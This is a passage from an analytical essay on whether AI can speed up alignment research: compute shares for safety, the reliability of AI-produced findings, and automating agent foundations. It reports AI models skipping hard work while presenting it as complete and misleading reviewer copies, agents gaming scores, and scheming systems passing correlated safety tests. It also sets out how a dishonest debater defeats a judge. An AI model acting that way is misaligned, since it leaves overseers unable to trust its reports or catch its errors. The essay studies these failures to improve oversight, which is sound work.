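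Most of the effect comes from the growth in safety research rather than from the slowdown in capabilities research. Raising safety's share of computing power from 6 to 29 percent gives it almost five times as much, but leaves capabilities research with about three quarters of what it had and 87 percent of its speed. A company could therefore help alignment a great deal while slowing down only modestly, although even that might seem too much if a rival were a few months behind.

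These shares are within the range that people have proposed. OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team 20 percent. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests 25 percent once models pass a capability level well above today's, mostly by analogy with what nuclear plants spend on safety. Gan cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of research budgets on safety and ethical use.

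Dean and Larsen propose a larger change. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computing power without an agreement to slow down and 20 percent with one. Under the square-root assumption, this would slow capabilities research to 55 percent of its former speed and give alignment research about 1.8 times as much calendar time, before counting any computing power moved to safety. Such commitments might be enforceable, because outsiders can check computing power more easily than most other research inputs. Anthropic made this point when it released its figures, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

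Gan also finds that a company should usually use more of the extra computing power early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger from everything that follows. In the scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, though customers give up some services as a result. The 75 percent is an assumption, and the size of the drop depends on other guesses about how safety research works. The advice may also be wrong if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough. The case for relying on AI labor just before transformative AI arrives assumes such an increase in productivity, so someone who accepts that case has less reason to follow Gan's advice.

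A company that raised its safety share to 29 percent could still give nothing to agent foundations. It would probably put most of the new resources into problems with clear scores or commercial value, where it could see results. Theorists outside the companies would then have to buy AI labor at market prices, and the companies would already have had the same models for some time. The forecast suggests that a company reverse that delay by using each new model only for safety research for its first month. If research ran at five times the ordinary speed, alignment would make five months of progress in that month, while the new model would add nothing to capabilities.

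## Whether faster research can be trusted

The calculations so far assume that a program is finished once it has done enough work. But researchers can think they have reached their goal and be wrong. A training method might seem to make a system honest when it has only taught the system to recognize honesty tests. A theorem might be correct but use a definition of honesty that leaves out the dangerous cases. If AI speeds up a program but also makes such mistakes more common, the extra speed may help little.

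### Finished and sound

Let q be the chance that a program is sound, given that it appears to be finished. The chance of success is then

P(D ≤ T) × q.

In the four-date example, AI help raised the chance of finishing in time from 50 to 75 percent. Suppose q is 0.9 when people do all the work, so the chance of success without AI is 45 percent. If q stays at 0.9 with AI help, the chance of success rises to about 68 percent. If q falls by a third, to 0.6, the chance of success is 45 percent, the same as without AI. If q falls below 0.6, AI help lowers the chance of success.

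This calculation lowers q for every arrival date, which is probably too harsh. In the example, AI helps only in the last four years before arrival. If T is 30, the program finishes before the help starts. If T is 20, AI takes part in only the last two of the program's 18 years of work, but if T is 10, it takes part in 12 of them. Suppose, then, that q drops to 0.4 when T is 10 but stays at 0.9 for the two later dates. The chance of success is then 55 percent, still better than the 45 percent without AI. Even unreliable help seems worth having, because without it the program would certainly fail when T is 10.

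However, a false success can be worse than a known failure, because people who know they have no solution might delay the new system or restrict what it can do, while people who wrongly believe they have one will go ahead. Suppose developers who know they have no solution would still avoid disaster 50 percent of the time. A finished program with a q of 0.4 then makes things worse, because relying on it works only 40 percent of the time. Someone who expects companies to race ahead whatever the research shows should therefore accept fairly unreliable help, but should demand a much higher q if they think a clear failure would persuade governments to step in.

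### How well people can check the work

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people check it. The easiest kind to check is the "number-go-up" work that Anthropic's agents did, where researchers mainly look at whether a measurement improved. The measurement can still improve for the wrong reason, as it did when agents gamed their scores.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data. This category includes mathematics and much empirical alignment research. For example, researchers found that training language models to write insecure code made them misaligned in other ways. Other people can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations, though no single score can measure what the finding means. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers have an advantage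 over most scientists because they can experiment at computer speed and look inside the systems they study.

Conceptual research is the hardest kind to check, because people can only think about it and argue. Work counts as conceptual if it lacks a good check, regardless of how original or abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because researchers could test it with mathematics and observation. Work can also change category. For example, ideas about how a model might deceive its trainers were once almost entirely speculative, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

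Even a purely experimental program may depend on conceptual work at the end. To decide that a system is safe to use, people have to combine many kinds of evidence into a judgment about situations that nobody has tested, and Carlsmith considers that judgment at least partly conceptual.

### The overall safety assessment

Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine this last step in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to help align the next. Before deploying a new generation, the developer needs an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The estimated risk has to be low, and the estimates have to be calibrated, so that agents given a 99 percent probability of not scheming turn out not to be scheming about 99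 percent of the time. Agents that pass then help write the assessment of their successors.

If the research fails to find a way to align the next generation of AI, the developer will know. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the case where the assessment is convincing but wrong. They set aside deliberate sabotage by AI systems, which would make the research even harder to trust.

Their argument uses Leike's earlier distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state a rule for recognizing one. The dangerous tasks are those where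 human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what experiments on today's models imply about a much more capable model.

Carlsmith's categories describe whole areas of research, while "crisp" and "fuzzy" describe single tasks, and most projects contain both kinds. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up each scenario and what to report. So a developer who hands over only the work that looks crisp also hands over many fuzzy judgments.

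#### Errors in single results

Nobody would test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers measure things that ought to be related to its alignment, such as its answers on honesty tests or its internal activity. They then judge how much these measurements reveal about its alignment, and they can get this wrong even if they carry out the study perfectly.

Scientists in other fields make this kind of mistake too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. Physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because they kept testing their ideas. Psychologists have found it harder to correct such mistakes, since their hypotheses are more difficult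 to verify.

Alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover from a mistake, because the test that reveals it could itself be a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for the Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may be a poor guide to its effects on patients. A company that wants AI to make money can get more direct feedback by testing it first with a virtual trading account and then with a real one, and it survives a bad result at either stage. But directly testing a method for aligning superintelligence requires building a superintelligence.

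The contrast is less sharp for today's systems, because developers find misalignment through ordinary use and correct it in the next version. They can no longer learn this way once a system is capable enough that its first serious failure could be impossible to recover from.

#### Errors in combining results

An assessment can also be wrong even if every result in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

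Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new system is scheming. A system that isn't scheming passes every test, and a scheming system has a 50 percent chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. So if a system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one theory, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system passes every test. A scheming system's overall chance of passing all ten is then slightly more than 10 percent. If a system passes them all, the chance that it is scheming is about 9 percent, more than ninety times the figure for independent tests.

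| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they share a theory that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 9.1% |

Another ninety tests of the same kind barely change the figure. One more test that doesn't depend on the theory would lower it from 9.2 to 4.8 percent, if a scheming system also has a 50 percent chance of passing that test. AI agents could easily supply the ninety tests, but someone has to notice that the tests share an assumption. That can be difficult, because a group of papers can depend on one another in ways that comparing any two of them doesn't reveal.

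### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers make both kinds of error, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors will be harder to spot in research done by AI.

The first is optimization pressure. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to people. This improves the work where people judge well, but where they judge badly it leaves the errors they are least likely to catch. Greenblatt describes something similar in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), drawing mostly on his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the difficult parts and presented the work as complete. Misleading write-ups sometimes convinced other copies of the model that he had review the work. The reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real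 progress, partly because the runs that cheated got less done but looked better.

This is one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, and newer models have replaced both of these models. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Those tasks matter most for a safety assessment, and customers are unlikely to complain about the behavior on them.

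AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being tested recognize the test. That is easy to fix once somebody notices. But models can also recognize who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an agent could give a test away through details that no human reviewer would think to check.

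The third reason is that AI models' mistakes are more correlated than those of human scientists. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and are likely to have the same blind spots, whereas separate groups of human scientists make somewhat different mistakes and criticize one another. Different models also tend to share errors, which limits the benefit of using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, and that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84 percent, compared with 91 percent for the best single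 model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share confident errors on hard science questions, though its sample was very small.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where an attractive wrong option can mislead many models at once. Models can be wrong in more ways when doing research, so their errors there may be less correlated. But safety assessments have no answer key, and agreement between models is one of the first things people might look to for reassurance.

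The remaining two reasons are volume and arguments that people can't follow. Anthropic's August experiment alone produced about 1,600 attempts, each with its own short paper. Reviewers who face that much material will hurry, and a shared assumption could go unnoticed in many more places in an assessment that draws on it. People may be unable to follow the arguments because a method for aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts that no human has, or on patterns that an AI system has learned from large amounts of data and can't put into words. This second problem should matter much less for the first automated researchers than for later ones.

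Errors could also spread if agents start to design the measurements. A flaw in a new metric would affect every later study that tries to improve scores on it.

These are reasons to expect q to fall, but none of them shows by how much. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* (2026) proposed testing this directly by giving safety researchers faulty AI work, without telling them it was faulty, and seeing whether they caught the flaws. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands, though a similar one might.

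### Human research has errors too

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors. For someone deciding whether to use AI, q matters only relative to its value without AI. If a human program has a q of 0.6, the rise from 50 to 75 percent is still a net gain as long as q with AI help stays above 0.4. People can also use AI agents to rerun experiments and look for bugs in work that no human would have had time to check twice, which could raise q above the human level.

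When people judge a colleague's work, it helps that they usually know the colleague is trying to get it right. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi, partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. People have less evidence about how an AI system produced a result, so they need to check the result itself more carefully.

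He also replies, more ambitiously, that automated empirical research can improve the methods of checking. If agents become reliable at experiments before they become reliable at conceptual work, people could use them to run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise conceptual work. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties could use the model to reproduce them. Or they could plant a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and test whether hearing two AI systems debate the argument helps those people see it.

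An older set of experiments shows both the promise and the difficulty of this approach. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, described them in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but then found one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater gave an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the other could answer that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says there is still no good solution to this problem.

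Another approach is to train agents on judgments that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to judgments they can't. Carlsmith suggests training a model on problems at one level of difficulty, testing it on slightly harder ones that people can still mark, and using the result to predict how it will do on the next level. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that prediction without being able to judge the harder task. Irving expects an abrupt change at about the point where people stop understanding what the systems do. He recalls that Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022, had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems once the team had trained it on poetry. The example is weak evidence about current models, which have improved a great deal, but it shows that good behavior on one kind of task can fail to carry over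 to another.

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he points out that the first automated researcher needs to be only about as good as human experts, who will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. He thinks researchers can make much of alignment measurable. Where agents lack judgment, people could let them try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and have the agents replicate those many times. Replication works well against lucky results and coding mistakes, but it does little about a flawed assumption that every replication shares, as the hundred tests above show.

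Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending a good part of the year on them. But he says that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small share of his team's time. A commenter replied that such judgments are made throughout the process, from how an agent structures its code to which patterns it chooses to mention, so nobody can separate them and check them all. Most of these choices probably don't matter much, but a choice that takes a minute can determine whether a month of experiments produces meaningful results, so the time spent on them is a poor measure of their importance.

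People who know that some AI research is bad, but not which parts, might also protect themselves by letting each result change their minds only slightly. This reduces the risk of false confidence, but it lowers the multiplier, because a thousand papers that people half believe may be worth no more than a few dozen good ones. Careful checking also slows research. In the four-date example, when T is 10, the program finishes only about five months before transformative AI arrives. If checking the result then takes six months, it ends too late, and the chance of finishing in time falls back to 50 percent.

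### What might help

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers have to train agents to do hard fuzzy tasks reliably, and that nobody yet knows how. Existing supervision methods mostly break a question into smaller ones that people can answer. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgment, and the methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated. One of their proposals is to test agents on forecasting questions about related events, which would show whether the agents can combine such evidence correctly. Another is to have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. This would give at least a rough idea of which errors get through.

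Another proposal is for an agent to periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The accuracy of its predictions would measure how much the new studies had preserved. People could then check a few papers instead of thousands. If the original papers all share a mistaken assumption, a faithful condensation would contain it too, but the mistake would be easier for people to find.

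In June 2026 Irving and his coauthor Jacob Pfau helped launch Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate much of its alignment research. It plans to combine theory with experiments, because each can filter out false progress that the other misses. In the ten-test example, a mathematical argument would be most useful if it didn't rely on the theory behind the tests. Resolution also plans to have models check their work against models from another family, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that this will catch less than one might expect. Its founders are not confident that automation will work in time, and plan to study how it could fail while trying to make it succeed.

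## Whether slow theoretical programs can be automated

Slow theoretical programs have the most to gain from AI help, because they have the least chance of finishing without it. They may also be the hardest to automate. Alignment theory scored lowest of the ten research areas in the forecast described earlier, and much of it is conceptual work, which people find hard to check.

Agent foundations is the main example of a slow theoretical program. Its researchers choose a question, look for definitions that make it precise, prove results about what they have defined, and connect those results to real AI systems. They often go back and forth between these steps, since a failed proof can reveal that a definition was wrong. AI has become extremely good at proof, but it is much less clear that it is good at the other three steps.

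The Alignment Forum's page on *agent foundations* lists some very broad questions, such as how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full, and how it can reason when it doesn't know everything that follows from its own beliefs. Researchers call the second problem logical uncertainty. For example, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may still be unsure whether a particular 200-digit number is prime, although the rules determine the answer. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for that kind of doubt. *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes the more practical question of how to tell whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an optimizer or an agent, which could help people evaluate the safety of real systems.

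### Proving results

In August 2026 an Anthropic staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, although an unreleased version improved a long-standing bound on a related problem. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It proves both the hypothesis and a more general version of it.

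Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Several separately written programs also accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved reliable.

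Most of the work of checking and shortening the proof was quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that by the evening of the release, all 175,187 files had compiled and two independent checkers had accepted the full proof, one in under half an hour. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a check of both versions that found no errors.

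In early December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. It constructed an "exotic" sphere, a space that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The model's six papers also show, for example, that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but the Lean proof doesn't cover those further results.

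In September, OpenAI's model had already proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. According to Scientific American, OpenAI certified that proof in Lean too. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives a broader picture of what AI can prove than a few famous problems, which could be misleading. As of October 7, it lists 188 papers by an internal OpenAI model, some with Lean proofs, in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic, computability, probability and several other subjects. Agent foundations relies on a number of these subjects, so the collection is probably better evidence than a result in topology about whether AI can prove theorems in that field.

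Proof is therefore unlikely to remain the main bottleneck in agent foundations, at least for theorists who can use models this strong. Still, there seems to be no comparably well-known AI result in agent foundations itself. Few people may have tried, since a famous conjecture attracts far more effort than a theorem about idealized agents. A more basic reason may be that the first of the four checks is harder in this field. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so checking its statement took little new work. For a theorem about agents or goals, deciding whether the formal statement captures the intended idea could take longer than all the other checks combined.

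### Choosing the question

People chose the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, and other people had posed them long before. Alpöge praises the taste of the people at OpenAI who decided what their model should work on. He says one of their earlier results convinced him Navier–Stokes would soon be solved. Picking a promising problem from a list of precise open problems takes skill, but agent foundations has few precise problems to pick from.

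The experiments by Kirgis, Li and their colleagues are discouraging here, because the agents settled for less interesting claims when a broad question was difficult, and designed harder benchmarks when a person gave them the aim.

This weakness might not slow a program down much, though. A good theorist could spend a week choosing a question that keeps a team of agents busy for a year. The theorist becomes a bottleneck only if the agents constantly need new directions, which they might in theoretical work. Each result raises further questions, most of which lead nowhere, and someone has to recognize the few worth pursuing.

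### Finding the right definitions

A definition in agent foundations has to capture something people already care about. The essay *Agent foundations*, subtitled "not really math, not really science", points out that axioms and theorems in mathematics, by contrast, need not reflect anything real.

An optimizer could be defined as a system that ends up in a small set of states from a wide range of starting points. This definition covers a chess program, which steers most games toward a win, but it also covers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. AI could probably prove many theorems about the systems that fit the definition, but none of them would settle whether the ball should count. A definition that includes the ball is not much use for finding dangerous planning inside a neural network.

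In the Poincaré work, people had supplied even some of the concepts that the AI used. The lead paper's argument relies on "lasagna modules", which Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. These modules give an invariant, a mathematical object that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If two spaces have different invariants, no smooth equivalence between them can exist. The AI carried out a program that human mathematicians had partly designed. (The Lean proof uses another route, based on counting objects called monopoles, and the lasagna argument has no Lean proof yet.)

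AI seems able to invent concepts. Any long proof needs many intermediate constructions, and AI must have devised a large share of those in the Riemann proof. Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He was especially struck by Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of certain constructions, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

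But a construction inside a proof is good enough if the proof works, whereas theorists have only weaker tests for a definition of agency. They can check whether it gives the right answer in clear cases, whether the theorems they would expect follow from it, and whether definitions that start from quite different ideas turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, for example, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed very different definitions of what it means to compute something. Proofs that these definitions covered the same functions did a lot to convince people that they had found the right concept.

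AI could make this kind of testing much easier. Comparing 20 candidate definitions of an agent means checking 190 pairs, which is too many for a few theorists but perhaps a modest job for a model that can prove hard theorems. The model could also search for awkward cases like the ball in the bowl. Theorists would then discard bad definitions much sooner. But a person or an AI would still have to propose a good one, and all 20 candidates might share the same mistaken assumption.

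### What theorists report

By early 2026, theorists who used AI in this work had found it little help with new ideas. In March someone asked on the forum LessWrong what current models could do for agent foundations (*What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*). One theorist answered that a colleague tried to hand work to language models at least once a day on average. According to the theorist, the models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts that bore on the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were almost always useless, producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together.

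Coding had gone much better. The theorist said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had sped it up dramatically. The agent wrote simple experiments well and mostly tested what they had asked it to test, but its taste was mediocre, and they would not have trusted it to work on their research code unsupervised.

These reports fit the division into steps, since the models helped with known mathematics and simple tests but not with new concepts. But they come from one pair of people using models that have since been replaced. Claude went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to helping prove it in about three months, so a report from March is weak evidence about December. When asked later about the newer Fable and Sol models, the theorist said they were better at things earlier models already did fairly well, but that the "jury's still out" on novel theory. The person who asked had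 noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

The theorists' disappointment could be due to confusion in their own field's concepts. A model that has learned from a confused literature may reproduce the confusion, and even a very capable model might find little to build on. AI's current output would then be a poor guide to its potential in the field, because that output could improve suddenly once people had found one or two good concepts.

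### Connecting results to real systems

According to a survey of AI safety quoted in the same discussion, the plan for agent foundations is to work out what any aligned optimizer must be like and which designs are impossible, then use this understanding to design systems that stay safe even when they reflect on and change themselves. This plan can work only if the theory applies to systems that people can build.

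Critics say the field has never connected its idealized models with real AI, and that its theories seem to ignore how today's systems are built or trained. One agent foundations researcher replies that this misunderstands the aim, which is a general theory of agency that does make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critics respond by asking for those predictions.

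AI agents could do much of the practical work in theoretical programs, since they already handle the engineering of experiments well. It is harder to decide, before the experiments, what the theory's terms correspond to in a real network. A theorem might concern a system with a fixed goal and a clear boundary between itself and its surroundings, but a language model has billions of parameters, none of them labeled as a goal. If researchers match the terms badly, they can reach a false conclusion even with a correct theorem and a well-run experiment.

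People might turn part of this work into a kind of problem agents already excel at. They could train thousands of small networks, some to plan ahead and some to follow memorized rules, and score each proposed test on how well it distinguishes the two kinds. The agents would probably find something that scored well, as they did with deception and the other failures in Anthropic's August experiment. But the networks would have to differ in the right ways, and choosing those differences requires a working idea of what planning is. A test that works on small networks may also fail on large ones.

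### If only proof is automated

By Amdahl's law, if proof takes up 40 percent of the work and AI does it instantly while everything else stays the same, the program runs at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. The table shows what happens if AI also helps with the other steps. It assumes that choosing questions takes 10 percent of the time, finding definitions 35 percent, proof 40 percent and connecting results to real systems 15 percent. These shares are made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The last column shows how much work a program would do in four years at each speed.

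| What AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Years of work done in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Proof becomes instant | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| The same, and connecting results becomes 5 times as fast | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| The same, and finding definitions becomes twice as fast | 3.3 | 13.1 |
| The same, but finding definitions becomes 10 times as fast | 6.1 | 24.2 |

The 18-year program in the four-date example needs to do 12 years of work in its last four years to finish when T is 10. Automating proof and the work of connecting results isn't enough, but the program would finish if finding definitions also became twice as fast. The thirty-year program with five years left would need to do 29 years of work in the last four, which is more than even the bottom row allows.

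Much faster proof could help more than the first row implies, because theorists would change how they work. They could try many rough definitions and have AI explore the consequences of each, instead of thinking for months before committing to one. If proof became 100 times as fast, the Cobb–Douglas formula used earlier for code would multiply the program's output by 100^0.4, or about 6.3, while Amdahl's law would give just under 1.7. The actual gain depends on how far a large number of proofs can replace careful thought about what to define. Some replacement seems likely, given how the study of computation went, but 6.3 looks too optimistic for a field whose theorists mostly lack good candidate definitions to test.

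### Soares's argument from serial time

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the best-known argument that such a program can't be hurried. In 2022 he asked readers to imagine that aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. The four pieces can be done in parallel, so the whole project takes 25 years, and W is 25.

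Soares was arguing with researchers who justified work on AI capabilities by saying that it also helped alignment. If highly capable AI is 26 years away, the project in his example finishes with a year to spare. Research that brings AI two years closer makes the project fail, even if it also completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

He chose these numbers for illustration and said his real view was more complicated, so his reasoning for the 25 years matters more than the figure. Soares doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without going off alone for several years to rework the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often advance by developing a slightly wrong framework, after which a new generation grows up with its technical tools and is young enough to find a better way to see the problem. If alignment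 needs three rounds of this, he thinks five years will be far too short, no matter how many brilliant people join at the end, and that even 25 years would be fast.

He thinks work that relies on observing how AI systems behave is much easier to divide, because many people can make observations at once. One reader objected that engineers have sped up enormously in wartime. A defender answered that engineers can divide their work because they already know roughly what they are building. The defender said alignment researchers could do the same once they had a framework, but finding the framework is the slow part.

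### Many copies or faster thinking

AI can add research labor by running more copies of a model or by running models that think faster than people, and the two have different effects in Soares's argument. More copies are like more staff, so they can finish the 900 divisible years of work quickly but can't shorten the pieces that can't be split among researchers. A model that thinks ten times as fast as a person might cut one of those pieces from 25 years to 2.5. In Finnveden's estimate of 15,000 researchers working for 15 months in each calendar month, only the 15-fold speedup shortens a 25-year piece of this kind, to 20 months.

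If transformative AI is five years away, a program that needs 25 years of sequential work can still finish in time if AI does all four steps at ten times the ordinary speed for the last 2.2 years. But if people need two of those 25 years to absorb and judge the new ideas, and AI can't shorten them, speeding up the rest tenfold cuts the total to 4.3 years rather than 2.5.

Human understanding did lag behind proof in November. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft, written with help from three AI systems, explaining the Riemann proof. The draft reduced the main inequality to thirteen further claims and proved none of them outright. People can rely on the Riemann hypothesis without following the proof, because they understand what the hypothesis states. In agent foundations they would at least have to understand the definitions, and perhaps much more if the theory is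 meant to explain how agents work.

Copies might also help more than Soares allows. Some of the 25 years may be spent searching for an idea that works, and more independent researchers would probably find one sooner. The 25 years might, for example, consist of 10 years of thinking that has to happen in order and an average wait of 15 years for a lucky idea. If each researcher has the same constant chance of finding the idea, 100 independent researchers would cut the average wait to about eight weeks and the total to just over 10 years. If they also thought ten times as fast, the total would fall to about one year. But copies of the same model are not very independent and may all overlook the same idea.

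The delay might instead come from waiting for people who see the problem differently. Thinking faster within the old framework wouldn't help with that, and could produce ten times as many papers built on a bad concept. AI has some advantages over an older generation of scientists. A fresh copy has no reputation to protect, and developers can train a new model in months, whereas a new generation of researchers takes decades. Three rounds of training at six months each would take a year and a half. But the new model would learn from much the same books and papers as the old one, and nobody knows whether training on a flawed framework gives a model both the skill to use it and the independence to reject it.

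Whether AI mainly adds copies or mainly thinks faster also affects the race with capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can divide much of their work among many agents, so more copies would speed them up but barely speed up a theoretical program. Faster thinking could favor theory, which depends less on training runs.

### A test from the history of physics

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test would measure something close to the ability in dispute here, and Soares uses general relativity as an example of work that nobody could have hurried.

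Much of the material for general relativity was available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicted. Physicists still lacked the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time. An AI system that found this idea would have changed the framework of physics as well as calculated within it.

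What a success would show depends on how it happened. If a single copy succeeded after a week of continuous thought, that would be good evidence that fast thinking can compress the sort of work Soares had in mind. If only one of 10,000 copies succeeded, that would be evidence for parallel search instead, and someone would still have had to recognize the right answer among the other 9,999. The wording of the task could also reveal too much. Asking for a theory in which gravity bends space and time would give the system the main idea, while asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would leave much more to find. Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, proposed a theory of the second kind soon after 1911, and it turned out to be wrong.

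A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than exists now, so the system might fail because it was weaker in general. Developers could check for this by testing it on ordinary physics problems of the period.

Even a clear success would leave some doubt about whether AI could automate agent foundations, because the system could check its theory against Mercury's orbit, and no comparable measurement exists for a definition of agency. A closer test would be to train a system only on texts from before 1930 and ask it to define computation. People then had an informal idea of what it meant to follow a mechanical procedure, and the task was to make that idea precise. The system would have to propose a definition and argue for it without any measurement to confirm it, but its judges could compare its answer with what Church and Turing found.

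## What people should work on before AI can take over

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that it can make sense for people in slow theoretical programs to carry on even if they expect transformative AI within a few years, because AI may be able to finish what they start. This differs from the usual advice, which is to switch to work that they can finish in time.

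When people hand alignment research over to AI systems, or do it jointly with them, somebody will have to choose what the systems work on. It will be easiest to choose among directions that people have already described clearly. Research today adds to those directions and clarifies some of them. Nesov thinks that even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda is useful, because people can put it in a prompt. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to pursue.

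For example, a theorist might spend two years finding out why four natural definitions of an optimizer fail. The results don't help anyone building AI today, but a model given them can start with a fifth definition instead of proposing the first four again.

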